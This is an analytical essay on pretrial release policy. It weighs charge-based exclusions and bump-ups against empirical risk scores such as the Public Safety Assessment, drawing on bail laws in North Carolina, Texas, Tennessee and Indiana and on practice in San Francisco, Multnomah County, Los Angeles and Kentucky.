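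Laissle (2026) reported in *New report links rising North Carolina jail populations to Iryna's Law* that 38 North Carolina jails were over capacity by November 2026 and that advocates blamed the law. They may be right, but Crumpler reported in North Carolina Health News that many jails were at or near capacity when the law took effect. A further provision, not due to start until December 1, 2026, requires officials to order a mental health examination for some defendants, including anyone they reasonably believe is a danger to themselves or others.

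In Texas, supporters of new bail rules also began by citing deaths. Senator Joan Huffman, who wrote much of the 2025 package, told a committee that people out on bond had murdered 162 people in Harris County since January 2021, a figure from Crime Stoppers of Houston. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick said the Senate was "fighting for the families" (Community Impact, 2025). The deaths explain the urgency, but the count can't show how risky release was without the number of people on bond, or how many of the killers would have been kept in jail under a list of charges.

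Huffman's constitutional amendment became stricter as it moved through the legislature. At first it would have given judges more discretion to deny bail, according to The Texas Tribune's *Certain criminal suspects would be denied bail* (2025). The final version requires them to deny it in certain cases involving listed violent offences, according to The Texas Tribune's *Stricter bail rules win final passage in Texas Legislature* (2025). The requirement applies only if prosecutors also prove that the defendant is a threat to public safety or will not appear for trial, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Strongest Bail Reform Package In Texas History*.

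A purely automatic rule, which would have denied bail to unauthorised immigrants charged with certain felonies, failed in the same session. The House vote was 87 to 39 in favour, short of the 100 votes that a constitutional amendment needs (Community Impact, 2025). The Bail Project, a charity that campaigns against money bail, opposed that proposal but acknowledged "historic due process safeguards" in the amendment that passed. It was more worried by Senate Bill 9, another part of the package. As proposed, that bill added offences such as unlawful possession of a firearm to a list of charges that rule out release on a cheap or cashless bond. Defendants who can't get a cashless bond can still go home if they have the money. In *Texas Legislature Ends Session with Historic, but Imperfect, Pretrial Progress*, the charity called the bill an expansion of "wealth-based detention".

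Texas voters approved the amendment in November 2025, and it applies to offences committed from November 19 that year, according to TDCAA, the state's association of prosecutors. Lartey (2026) reported in *The Criminal Justice Election Results You Might Have Missed* that Governor Greg Abbott, who had made bail a priority, lost the 2026 election to Gina Hinojosa. Her victory doesn't undo the amendment, because changing it would take two-thirds of both legislative chambers and another public vote.

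Other states moved in the same direction in 2026. In May, Alabama voters agreed to let judges deny bail for certain violent offences. In November, more than two-thirds of Tennessee voters approved a much longer list of charges for which judges can deny bail. Previously, judges there could deny it only for first-degree murder. McGee (2026) reported in *Tennesseans change bail rules for several crimes with passage of Amendment 1* that supporters argued high bail amounts let dangerous defendants with money buy their way out. The state's sheriffs and district attorneys backed the measure.

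On the same day, Indiana voters approved an amendment, with 59 percent of the vote, that lets judges deny bail when the evidence of guilt is strong and the defendant poses a substantial risk to others, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Voters back tougher crime penalties, reject marijuana rollbacks* (2026). This is a different kind of rule because it relies on a finding about the person rather than a list of charges. Public support for tighter release rules is clearly strong, but it doesn't always extend to exclusions.

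### Like cases and open challenges

If a court lets each judge decide how much weight to give the charge, a man booked for robbery may be released by Monday's judge when Tuesday's would have kept him in jail. A written rule makes the recommendation the same whichever judge is sitting. It can also be easy to apply, as it mostly was for San Francisco's staff.

People can also see a written rule and fight it. In Washington, D.C., a 2024 law expanded a presumption of detention for certain charges, but only until the end of 2026. Keeping the expansion required a new bill, and the D.C. Council scheduled the first reading for December 1. The day before, the ACLU of DC published *ACLU-D.C. to the D.C. Council* (2026), urging members to vote no. An unwritten habit among some judges of detaining people charged with robbery would be much harder to campaign against.

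A published rule can still leave it unclear which offences it covers. Tennessee's amendment covers any crime for which a convicted person must serve at least 85 percent of the sentence. Senate leaders listed 71 offences in all, while a local research group estimated that the number could exceed 140, as McGee reported. Writing the rule into a tool would at least force officials to settle which offences count, because staff can't apply a list until someone has written it out.

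The larger difficulty is deciding which cases are alike. Two people charged with robbery may have very different records, but an exclusion based on the charge ignores the difference. Bail schedules also treated people with the same charge alike. Gouldin recounts that in 2019 a federal court ruled against San Francisco's schedule, which set amounts "without regard to any risk factors". The ruling suggests that this kind of consistency isn't enough to justify taking away someone's liberty. It doesn't condemn advisory exclusions, though, because a schedule could keep someone in jail without any judge considering the case.

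### Keeping the court's trust

A 40-year-old with no criminal record who is booked for murder gets the PSA's lowest scores for missing court and for a new arrest. The murder charge isn't enough by itself to trigger the violence flag. Without the exclusion, San Francisco's grid would have recommended release with court reminders.

Few judges would follow that recommendation, and some might start to doubt the tool in theft cases too, where it draws on far more data. If a judge did follow it and the defendant killed someone, the public might turn against the whole system. North Carolina's legislators acted quickly after one killing, which suggests this fear is realistic. On this argument, an exclusion for a few extreme charges protects the many low-risk people whom the tool helps to release.

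The federal guidance gives this some support. Under that guidance, a matrix should reflect a consensus among the people who use it, and frequent departures from its recommendations are a sign that the consensus has broken down. The court should then either rebuild agreement or change the matrix. But this is advice about managing a tool, not evidence that recommending release in a murder case makes judges ignore the score in other cases.

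A court could also avoid the embarrassing recommendation by having the tool make no recommendation in murder cases. Preserving trust is a reason not to print "release with court reminders" on the form, but printing "Release Not Recommended" requires another reason, such as the gravity of the possible harm. Exclusions also don't guarantee that judges will agree with the tool. San Francisco had a long list of exclusions, and its judges still often departed from the framework's recommendations.

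## The case for an empirical score and a judge free to depart from it

Opponents of exclusions want the tool only to estimate risk from data, and the judge to decide how much the charge should count. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) took this view in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* after examining San Francisco's use of the PSA. The Berkeley researchers interviewed a deputy public defender, a computer scientist, a policy director at the ACLU and two people with past convictions. They learned that murder was an exclusion by default and that counties could add others.

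They recommended abolishing the exclusions, or at least stopping counties from adding more. Their ideal was an empirical score that a judge could freely override, though they also outlined a new tool that would refer uncertain cases to the judge.

### What a fixed rule adds to a score

Faddoul and colleagues argue that the purpose of a risk tool is to challenge human intuition with evidence. The rules they call "step-two exclusions" defeat that purpose because officials often base them on intuition. A computer adds nothing by flagging a charge the judge can already see, and a judge who thinks nobody booked for robbery should be released can apply that policy without a tool. They write that if a charge does matter, its weight should come from data.

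The point about intuition is sound, because an exclusion changes the recommendation only when the score alone would lead to a milder one. If new data had shown that robbery defendants with short records were as safe to release as people accused of theft, no robbery defendant's recommendation would have changed under San Francisco's rules until officials amended the list.

But this objection works only against exclusions based on a prediction of arrest. The PSA estimates how likely an arrest is, not how much harm the crime would do. An official who excludes murder because another killing would be so terrible may accept the estimate completely, and rearrest figures can't show that the official is wrong about how bad a killing is. Readers can't tell from a list of excluded charges whether officials chose each one because they thought an arrest was likely or because they thought the crime would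 be so harmful.

Faddoul and colleagues give two examples of what intuition might miss, one being that a person who kills their spouse is often no risk to the rest of society. They cite no evidence for this, so it is also an intuition. It may be true, but the accused could flee or threaten children, relatives or witnesses. Testing the claim would require data on how people charged with killing a spouse behave when released before trial, and judges probably release few of them.

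Their other example, that many defendants are innocent, is more convincing, but it applies to the score as well. A pending charge adds 3 points to the PSA's new-arrest total, more than any other factor, and it is just as unproven as the robbery. The score at least makes some allowance for innocence, which an exclusion does not. If many people with pending charges were innocent and were not arrested again, the link between pending charges and new arrests would be weaker in the data, and the factor would add fewer points.

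Faddoul and colleagues wrongly write that charges are not an input to the PSA. One of their own footnotes lists "current violent offense" among the nine factors. Because of that factor, a 19-year-old booked for robbery starts with 3 of the 4 points needed for the violence flag, and any past conviction or pending case adds the fourth. Without the exclusions, the PSA would still count the charge, with a weight taken from data, as Faddoul and colleagues say they want, though it gives every violent charge the same weight.

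An exclusion rule adds something even when the judge can see that the charge is robbery, because policymakers use the rule to tell the judge how much they think robbery should count. They could do this in a separate policy document, however, and judges would then be less likely to mistake a policy choice for a statistical finding.

### Whether removing the rule would change anything

The claim that judges can apply an exclusion without a rule is awkward for reformers, because if judges would detain robbery defendants anyway, removing the rule will free hardly anyone.

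An exclusion rule can't be both redundant and a major cause of detention. Suppose police book 100 people for robbery, all with scores that would otherwise lead to a recommendation of release. If judges would detain 60 of them without the exclusion and 70 with it, the exclusion causes 10 detentions. If they would detain 70 either way, it causes none.

San Francisco's public defender's office told Faddoul and colleagues that judges followed more than 90 percent of recommendations against release. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those people the judges would have detained without the recommendation. It also seems hard to reconcile with Skog and Lacoe's later finding that judges released 27 percent of people recommended against release by the first arraignment.

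Still, there is reason to expect a printed recommendation to have some effect. Faddoul and colleagues note that some places require judges to explain on the record why they departed from the tool. An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 10, a 2018 measure to abolish cash bail, had a similar requirement, but legislators dropped it. Where a court has both this requirement and a robbery exclusion, a judge must explain releasing the man in the San Francisco example but can detain him without explaining a departure. Without the exclusion, a judge who detains him must explain why, and his lawyer can contest the explanation. Removing the exclusion could therefore matter even when the judge's decision stays the same.

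### How the PSA's sponsors changed their advice

The PSA's sponsors have also turned against exclusions. The first places to use the tool had a decision-making framework that matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision. Arnold Ventures replaced that framework with the release conditions matrix in 2018, when it made the PSA publicly available. A court is supposed to use the matrix only after a judge has decided to release someone.

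Many early users kept the old design. In Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, issued in spring 2021, the sponsors urged them to drop the framework, eliminate bump-ups and remove detention recommendations from any matrix. They also advised against including money bail in the matrix or colouring its high-risk cells orange or red, since most people succeed on release.

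One of their reasons was that automatic increases for serious charges "can undermine the research basis of the tool". This is incomplete, because local officials choose the release level in each cell of the matrix and their choices are not determined by research. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* provides better support in its summary of research on pretrial monitoring. Two studies found that monitoring improved court appearance most among people at moderate or higher risk. For people at lower risk, two studies found that it had no effect or made things worse. Studies generally did not find that monitoring reduced arrests.

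This is a serious problem for bump-ups, which often add monitoring for people with low scores. In San Francisco, a misdemeanour domestic violence charge could add two phone check-ins a week for someone who would otherwise have been released with reminders under the matrix. The research suggests those calls may achieve nothing, or even do harm. But the findings concern missed court dates and arrests in general, so supervision could still protect a particular victim.

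The sponsors also argued that pretrial decisions should be individualised, so officials shouldn't make presumptions based solely on the charge. This is a better argument for letting the judge depart from the score than for the score itself. Everyone with the same nine answers gets the same PSA result, just as everyone booked for robbery got the same recommendation in San Francisco. The score uses finer categories than an exclusion does, but only the judge can consider the facts of one person's case.

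Due process was another reason, though it applies only to detention and not to bump-ups, which leave the person free. The law allows detention only after robust protections, so the sponsors concluded that a matrix should never recommend it. However, the federal sample grid in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Structured Decision-Making* includes a presumption of detention for violent felonies.

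The charge still matters to the detention decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* uses "decision framework" in a new sense, to mean a map of the decisions that police, prosecutors and judges make about an arrested person. A judge first checks whether state law allows detention, which often depends on the charge. If the law allows it, the judge can hold a hearing with protections like those the Supreme Court approved in *Salerno*. A judge can't deliberately detain someone who is legally ineligible, however high the person's scores. In effect, the sponsors want legislators to write the charge-based rules and judges to apply them at a hearing, rather than having such rules built into the tool.

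The judge would start with the law and the evidence in deciding whether to release the man booked for robbery. If the judge decided to release him, a grid like the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* would place him at level 1, the lightest of three levels, based on his scores of 2 and 3.

The sponsors can't easily force courts to follow this advice. In its 2022 requirements, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research distinguished core rules, which courts must obey, from best practices, which they should follow. The ban on changing the factors, points and scaling is a core rule, while keeping detention out of the matrix is a best practice. The organisation's later guide, *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, states that "overrides" of the scoring are "expressly prohibited". On bump-ups in the matrix, it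 only advises courts not to "artificially inflate" scores or release levels.

Software gives the sponsors more control. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Scoring App FAQs*, courts can't set up automatic bump-ups in the official scoring app. But courts can automate the PSA in other ways, and New Jersey still had its exclusions in 2026.

By 2026, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research was advising on its web page *Promoting Success* that the matrix "should never include detention" and that judicial officers always make the final decisions.

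The sponsors have been less categorical about raising the level of supervision because of the charge. Their early sample matrix kept such increases as optional "additional guidance". A matrix from California Courts (2024) for a different tool, part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, has similar wording. Under that matrix, the release level "may increase by one level" if the charge is robbery, arson, domestic violence or a sex crime against a person, or if the person allegedly used a weapon.

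The current guide to the matrix still leaves room for this. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research acknowledges that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and that many places therefore advise judges to consider a higher release level, or even the highest. Supporters of exclusions cite much the same case. The guide allows such advice but limits it, since otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule".

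Optional advice differs from an automatic increase because the judge can see the level that the scores support and decide whether the charge justifies a higher one. But if judges always follow the advice, the defendant gets the same level as under an automatic increase.

### Defendants who never get a score

Some courts don't assess people facing certain charges at all. Courts commonly adopt these policies to protect the public, but the Crime and Justice Institute argues in *Missing the Full Picture* (2021) that they can make the public less safe, partly because they leave judges without information in cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

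Suppose police book two men for the same violent felony. One is 45 and has no record, so the PSA would give him the lowest scores and no violence flag. The other is 21, has another case pending, and has missed court twice in the past year. His one past conviction was for a violent felony. The PSA would score him 5 for risk of missing court and 6 for risk of a new arrest, and would flag him for violence. If the court doesn't assess anyone facing that charge, the judge gets no score for either man and might set the same bail for both. If only the younger man can pay, he goes home and the older man stays in jail.

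The prosecutor would probably tell the judge about the younger man's record. But without the score, the judge can't draw on thousands of other cases to decide how much that record should count. The score would help more with predicting missed court dates and new arrests than violence, since the violence flag was barely better than chance in Multnomah County. Yet the risk of violence is probably why the court excluded the charge.

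The institute's argument is more persuasive for drunk driving, which some courts also exclude. Judges presumably release many people on this charge, so there should be plenty of data. The argument is less clear for probation violations, because the PSA's developers designed it for adults booked into jail on a pending charge, and someone held only for violating probation may not belong to that group.

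### Value judgements inside the score

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a score without exclusions also contains value judgements, which are harder to notice because they are expressed as numbers.

An empirical score still depends on a choice of what to predict. The PSA's new-arrest score treats all arrests alike, and *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), a study of more than 15,000 released felony defendants in New Mexico, notes that many studies of rearrest also combine everything from serious felonies to petty misdemeanours. Predicting rearrest also leaves out some of the harm at stake in the decision. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, treat the damage done by jail itself as a pretrial risk, but the PSA has no score for the chance that someone will lose their job because they were detained.

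Officials also have to decide what counts as violent. The PSA's researchers wrote their own definition, and each place applies it to local criminal law to make a list of violent charges. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review* notes that these lists can differ, and that the New Mexico county counts all arson charges as violent. An arson charge there adds 2 points towards the flag because local officials put it on the list. This has less effect than an exclusion, since the rest of the person's record still matters, but it is still a policy choice about charges that is built into the score.

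Faddoul and colleagues criticise the sharp cut-off in the PSA's age factor, which adds 2 points to the new-arrest total of anyone under 23. If the man in the robbery example had been 22, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4. From his 23rd birthday, the same record would have given him 3 points and a score of 3, even though people don't suddenly become safer when they turn 23. The developers chose a sharp cut-off because it made the tool simple.

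Even the final number can mislead, because the same score means different things in different places. In Kentucky data that Faddoul and colleagues reworked, 32 percent of released people with the highest missed-court score failed to appear, compared with just over half in New Mexico. A judge who sees only "6 out of 6" can't tell which rate is closer to the local one. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises courts to print the likelihood of success beside the score. This helps, though choosing to report success rather than failure also affects the emphasis. The organisation writes that even the highest-scoring people are more likely to succeed than fail. On the Calaveras grid, however, people with the highest new-arrest score have only a 47 percent chance of avoiding arrest.

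Measures of accuracy also involve value judgements. Faddoul and colleagues contrast the PSA's AUC of about 0.64 with the roughly 85 percent accuracy of predicting that everyone would appear, since about 15 percent of released people in the Kentucky data missed court. The two figures aren't comparable, because predicting the same outcome for everyone doesn't rank people and would have an AUC of 0.5. Counting correct predictions treats every mistake as equally bad, but someone who thinks a violent crime is far worse than an unnecessary week in jail would weight the mistakes differently.

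Even with these choices, a score differs from an exclusion. The PSA's developers based its points on the records of past defendants, and a local court can check whether higher scores still go with worse outcomes. But an exclusion is easier to understand. Anyone can read that robbery leads to "Release Not Recommended", while Faddoul and colleagues complain that the public can't see the data or the statistical model behind the PSA's points.

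Some critics conclude that courts should use neither the score nor the rules. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had once promoted these tools, wrote in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) that they add "a veneer of scientific objectivity" to "very weak guesses about the future". That criticism applies to the score as much as to any rules attached to it, and a judge's freedom to depart from the score answers it only if the judge knows how weak the score is.

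Letting judges depart from the score has its own risks. Upturn warned in its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that courts without clear guidance might use risk information inconsistently, in whatever way suited them in each case. Judges may also depart from the score to be stricter. In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Casey, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that a tool had shortened detention in one large southeastern county, largely because judges so often departed from its recommendations.

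## Designs that send some cases to a judge and settle others by rule

A fixed rule can determine who decides a case, although both sides of the debate have so far treated it as dictating the result, as when San Francisco's exclusion turned every robbery booking into "Release Not Recommended". For example, a court could order the jail to release everyone booked for shoplifting immediately and to hold everyone booked for robbery until a judge has heard from the prosecution and defense. The robbery rule would be as automatic as San Francisco's, but the judge would receive no recommendation against release. Courts that divide cases this way mostly do so by charge and record. One proposal would divide them by how clear the prediction is.

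### The Handoff Tree

Faddoul and colleagues criticised San Francisco's exclusions and outlined a replacement for the PSA called the Handoff Tree. It makes a prediction only when past cases clearly support one, and otherwise leaves the case to the judge.

The design is a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts people into smaller and smaller groups. The researchers' toy example predicts missed court dates from the defendant's age and how often they have missed court. The algorithm starts with records of past defendants whom judges released. It searches for the questions that best separate those who came to court from those who didn't, such as whether the person is older than 33 or has missed court more than three times. The answers divide the past defendants into clusters. Staff then answer the same questions about a new defendant to find the cluster most like that defendant.

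Each cluster gets either a label with an error rate or no prediction. The error rate is the share of past defendants in the cluster for whom the label was wrong.

| Cluster in the toy example | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Under 33, never missed court | "Very low risk", wrong for 13% |
| Aged 33 to 60, never missed court | A confident prediction, since almost all appeared |
| Under 33, missed court once | No prediction |
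| Missed court four or more times | "High risk", wrong for 60% |

The man booked for robbery is 30 and has never missed court, so his form would show "very low risk" and state that 13 percent of similar people missed court, with no recommendation. A 25-year-old who had missed court once would go to the judge without a prediction. The judge could ask why he missed it and whether the cause, such as a lack of transport, could be fixed. Judges can ask that about anyone, but Faddoul and colleagues hope that explicitly handing them such cases will discourage them from deferring to the tool when it is of little help.

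The "high risk" label is wrong for 60 percent of the people who get it, so that cluster is hardly a clear case. Faddoul and colleagues accept such labels because most released people appear in court, and even the worst clusters may contain more people who appear than who don't. They therefore need two limits on the error rate, one for "high risk" and another for "very low risk". If the limit for "high risk" were 50 percent, people who had missed court four times would go to the judge without a label. The researchers acknowledge that these limits reflect how many people society is willing to jail unnecessarily, but they don't say who should set the limits.

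A cluster's risk estimate can also be precise when its outcomes are mixed. If half of the 1,000 people in a cluster missed court, the estimated risk of about 50 percent is precise. It is also useful because it is far above the average risk, yet the tree would send the case to the judge without a prediction. A cluster of three people who all appeared would have an error rate of zero, although three cases are almost no evidence. Faddoul and colleagues recognise that very small clusters are unreliable, but a judge couldn't identify them from the error rate alone.

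They also hope that printing error rates will reduce racial bias. A tool can wrongly label a larger share of Black defendants "high risk" even when the same score carries the same risk for Black and white defendants. Suppose it labels 20 of 100 Black defendants and 10 of 100 white defendants "high risk", and 60 percent of each labelled group would appear in court. The label is wrong for 12 Black defendants and six white ones, but every form shows the same 60 percent error rate. That figure wouldn't reveal the disparity, though it might make judges more sceptical of the label, which would help Black defendants more because more of them have it.

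The design also leaves open whether records of 28-year-olds would help predict what a 22-year-old will do or would mislead. Two trees can fit the data equally well but split people differently, one by age and the other by past convictions, so a defendant's label can depend on an arbitrary choice between them. Averaging many trees in a "Handoff Forest" would reduce this problem, but it would make the reasons for a prediction harder to trace, and the researchers had not worked out how best to combine the error rates. They reported no test of either version on real cases.

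### Holding people until a hearing

Oregon's courts start with the charge. According to the Oregon Judicial Department's *Pretrial Release Order*, state law requires the presiding judge of each district to sort people and offences into three classes: release on recognizance, release with conditions, and no release until arraignment. The Oregon Office of the State Court Administrator's *Release Guidelines Categorization List* (2026) assigns every felony and misdemeanour to a class.

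In Multnomah County, staff look up the charge and check a second list, Multnomah County Circuit Court's *Criteria for Overriding Circumstances*. Some circumstances only add conditions. An offence with a named victim, for instance, moves a person from the first class to the second. Others keep the person in jail until arraignment. These include a new felony charge while another felony case is pending, a second arrest within 48 hours, or an alleged clear threat to harm the victim. A few work in the defendant's favour. Someone whose only charge is resisting arrest moves from the third class to the second, unless they have a serious case pending.

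A PSA score that calls for monitoring can move someone from the first class to the second, but no score can keep a person in jail. Four rules that took effect in January 2025 can keep a person in jail based on missed court dates. One covers anyone with more than five missed dates in the past three years (the court's slides describe it as five or more).

Multnomah County Circuit Court's *Presiding Judge Release Order* (2024) estimated from bookings between May and August 2024 that those four rules would keep 33 percent more people in jail until arraignment. The court planned an extra courtroom on Mondays and Tuesdays to handle the increase. In *Moving Forward*, an assessment of the county's pretrial system, Stone, Kotlaja and Magnuson (2025) reported trends suggesting that the new overrides had considerably changed who was released before arraignment.

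The man booked for robbery would very probably stay in jail at first, because the county holds everyone accused of a violent felony until arraignment. The judge could then release him without departing from any recommendation. A hold is therefore much milder than an exclusion, and it usually lasts a day or two. But it also applies to people whom any judge would release, and they spend that time in jail before anyone has considered their case.

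Los Angeles tries to spare some people the wait for arraignment. Under the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Felony Bail Schedule* (2025), police release people accused of many low-level offences on a promise to appear, either at the scene or after booking. For a middle group of offences, a magistrate reviews the case before arraignment, at any hour, using a risk report and the known facts. Unless the law rules out early release, the magistrate can put off the decision until arraignment only on clear and convincing evidence that no non-financial conditions would reasonably assure safety or appearance in court.

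A case also goes to the magistrate if someone accused of a low-level offence is on parole or felony probation or, for certain offences, has missed court three times in three years. Police can also request a review if they call within two hours of booking.

Under the Los Angeles rules, a magistrate individually reviews the middle group of cases, but most people accused of serious or violent crimes must pay a scheduled amount of bail or wait for arraignment. A man booked for robbery who has the money can therefore go home before any judge has considered his case, while someone accused of a lesser offence waits for a magistrate. The judge at arraignment can make a fresh decision.

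### Who may be considered for detention

A hold only delays release. Whether the judge may then detain the person is a separate legal question. Schnacke argues in *Changing Bail Laws* (2018) that the answer should depend on both the charge and the person's risk. He has written bail guidance for the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, and was responding to places that wanted to use risk alone instead of the charge.

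By his account, American laws that permit detention have always had two parts. The first is a "detention eligibility net", the group of people a judge may consider detaining, which the law usually defines by charge. The second is a "further limiting process", which is supposed to release everyone in the net except those who pose an extreme risk. Early laws typically put only capital defendants in the net and released even those defendants if the evidence of guilt was weak. The federal law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Salerno* has a wider net and a fuller hearing.

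Schnacke thinks the charge alone is a poor reason to detain anyone, because people accused of minor crimes are often more likely to miss court or be arrested again than people accused of serious ones. He had never seen a state that allowed automatic detention based on the charge alone. But a law that allowed detention of anyone with a high score would expose people to detention whatever their charge, including a shoplifter with several missed court dates. Requiring a serious charge would prevent the shoplifter's detention, and a hearing would let a judge release people who face a serious charge but pose little risk.

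Schnacke's model uses a list of charges in almost the opposite way from San Francisco. A listed charge only allows a judge to consider detention, and anyone whose charge isn't on the list must be released before trial.

He would also require lawmakers to justify every charge in the net with evidence, instead of relying on the hearing to correct an overlong list. He rejects presumptions of detention altogether. He objects to matrices that label people "detainable" when they have a legal right to bail, because a court can keep them in jail only by setting bail they can't afford.

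He warns that the net tends to grow, because when a released person commits a crime, it looks as though they should have been in jail, but nobody finds out which detained people would have behaved well. Multnomah County's list also grew in 2025, although its holds end at arraignment.

### Automatic release in Kentucky

Kentucky also used a fixed rule to decide which cases a judge would see, but people whose cases did not go to a judge were released automatically, without bail. The state's counties adopted this programme between 2013 and 2017. Before that, a pretrial officer described each case to a judge, usually by phone, and the judge set the terms of release within minutes.

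To qualify under the final version of the rules, people had to meet three conditions. They had to be in jail on a new arrest rather than, for example, a warrant for missing court. All their charges had to be non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, with some exceptions, and their two PSA scores had to add up to less than 8. The robbery defendant's scores of 2 and 3 total 5, so he would have qualified if police had booked him for shoplifting, but the robbery charge would have sent him to a judge. Charges ruled out more people than scores did, since only 34 percent of cases had eligible charges, while 75 percent had low enough scores. About 21 percent met all three conditions.

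*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county before and after the programme began. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among eligible defendants was due to automatic release. The study covered 99 counties and nearly 137,000 cases.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before | Effect of the programme |
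|---|---|---|
| Released with no bail | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Released within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | –43% |
| Missed court | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| Arrested again before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points |

The increase in rearrests was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly have been between a fall of 0.28 points and a rise of 1.68 points, and a rise that large would mean a fifth more rearrests than before. The increase in missed court dates is much more certain. For each extra person who missed court, the group spent 26 fewer days in jail in total. That seems a good trade for people accused of shoplifting or driving without insurance, and Albright found evidence that the programme saved the government money.

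The people whom the programme spared from bail were about twice as likely to miss court as those whom judges had already been releasing without bail. So judges had been able to pick out a more reliable group, but they had also set bail for many people who would have come to court without it. Only about 6.5 percent of the people spared bail missed court because of the change.

Most of the effect came from ending money bail, which was typically a few hundred dollars. Other defendants would have had unsecured bail, which they would owe only if they missed court or broke the law. Releasing these defendants without sending them to a judge got them out sooner and made little difference to their behaviour.

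The programme's effect on bail was large because officials had to apply it. Albright contrasts it with a reform elsewhere that relied on discretion and raised releases without bail by 11 points. But these results cover only people with minor charges and fairly low scores, so they can't show what would happen if a court automatically released people accused of robbery.

### Why fixed rules are hard to improve

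Albright could measure the effect of Kentucky's rule because it took effect partway through the period studied and didn't apply to many defendants. A rule that applies to everyone throughout the period is much harder to study. San Francisco's exclusion gave every robbery booking the same recommendation, so researchers have no robbery cases with a release recommendation to examine.

The usual methods for improving a policy require that similar defendants sometimes get different recommendations. Researchers can then compare the results, giving more weight to cases that got the less common recommendation. Under a fixed rule, the chance of the other recommendation is zero, so there are no such cases to compare. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) developed a method for fixed rules in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. Where a proposed rule agrees with the old one, the records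 already show the results. Where it differs, they calculate the range of results that fit both the data and a stated assumption. They then choose the rule whose worst possible result is best, keeping the old rule wherever a change might make things worse.

Take the PSA's violence flag, which appears at 4 points. Suppose 94 percent of people with 3 points, who have no flag, avoid a violent arrest. Suppose also that among people without a flag, this rate can change by at most 2 percentage points for each extra point on the scale. Without the flag, the worst cases would be:

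- at 4 points: 94 − (2 × 1) = 92 percent
- at 5 points: 94 − (2 × 2) = 90 percent

If 91 percent of flagged people avoid a violent arrest at both totals, removing the flag at 4 points is an improvement even in the worst case, but removing it at 5 points might make things worse, so the flag stays there. This method misses some possible improvements in order to avoid harmful changes, and whether it avoids them depends on the assumption about how fast the rate can change.

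Ben-Michael and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The best threshold stayed at 4 points if they treated a violent crime as at least 11 times as bad as flagging someone. Below that ratio, it rose to 6, which would remove 95 percent of the flags. Many people would put the ratio far above 11, since a flag is only a warning on a form. When the researchers counted the harm of cash bail instead of the harm of the flag, they found no change to the flag's points that they could safely recommend. They couldn't safely improve the county's matrix either.

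Their analysis of the matrix left out cases with automatic cash bail recommendations, such as those for certain serious violent charges. Those rules would probably be the hardest to improve. The violence flag combines several factors, so people just above the threshold resemble people just below it. But a robbery exclusion depends only on the charge, so researchers would have to assume that robbery defendants behave like people facing some other charge. A court could get better evidence by withholding the recommendation in a random selection of robbery cases, or several courts could drop the exclusion on different dates.

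### Doing without scores

The Pretrial Justice Institute would remove the score from all of these designs. The law allows detention to prevent flight or serious danger, and the institute argues that scores can't reliably predict either. Flight, for example, is rare. Only 3 percent of released felony defendants miss court and are still missing a year later.

The institute also argues that the data reflect unequal treatment by police and courts. In San Francisco, cases against Black defendants lasted an average of 90 days, compared with 77.5 for white defendants. A Black defendant who is arrested again is therefore more likely to have a case still pending, which counts against them on the PSA. Sending uncertain cases to a judge or choosing a better threshold would not correct the records behind the predictions.

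The institute instead proposes making very few people eligible for detention and holding robust hearings, much like Schnacke's model but without the score. It also proposes practical help in getting to court. In Kentucky, dropping the score would have meant automatic release for people with eligible charges and scores totalling 8 or more, a group that Albright's results don't cover.

Judges at the hearings would still have to make predictions, often from the same criminal records. The institute concedes that subjective judgments about the same facts would reproduce the bias less transparently. Its proposal therefore works best if the criteria for a hearing are so narrow that few people face one.

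## Whether charge-based rules predict better than the score

Someone can support an exclusion for robbery solely because another robbery would do so much harm. Most supporters also believe that people charged with grave crimes are more likely to be dangerous if released, as Congress did when it passed the Bail Reform Act. Researchers can test that belief, at least for people whom judges released. They can identify everyone a rule would have covered, count how many faced new charges before trial, and check whether the score would have predicted better for the same people.

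### New Mexico's proposed presumptions

In 2016, New Mexico voters amended the state constitution to let judges detain any felony defendant before trial, but only if a prosecutor asks for it and proves by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would protect the public. In 2021 and 2022, legislators proposed but did not pass presumptions of detention that would have shifted this burden to defendants with certain charges or records.

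Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, worked out whom such rules would have covered among 15,134 felony defendants in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque. All were arrested and had their cases end between July 2017 and June 2021, and courts had released them for at least part of the time in between. All had PSA scores, so the researchers could compare charge-based rules with score-based ones. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. A new charge is one that prosecutors filed for a crime during the pretrial period, and a violent one can be a felony or a misdemeanour.

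| Group | People | Any new charge | New violent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released felony defendants | 15,134 | 18.1% | 5.0% |
| Charged with a violent felony | 5,986 | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Charged with any other felony | 9,148 | 20.7% | 3.8% |
| Charged with a first-degree felony | 136 | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Three or more past violent convictions | 970 | 23.2% | 8.0% |
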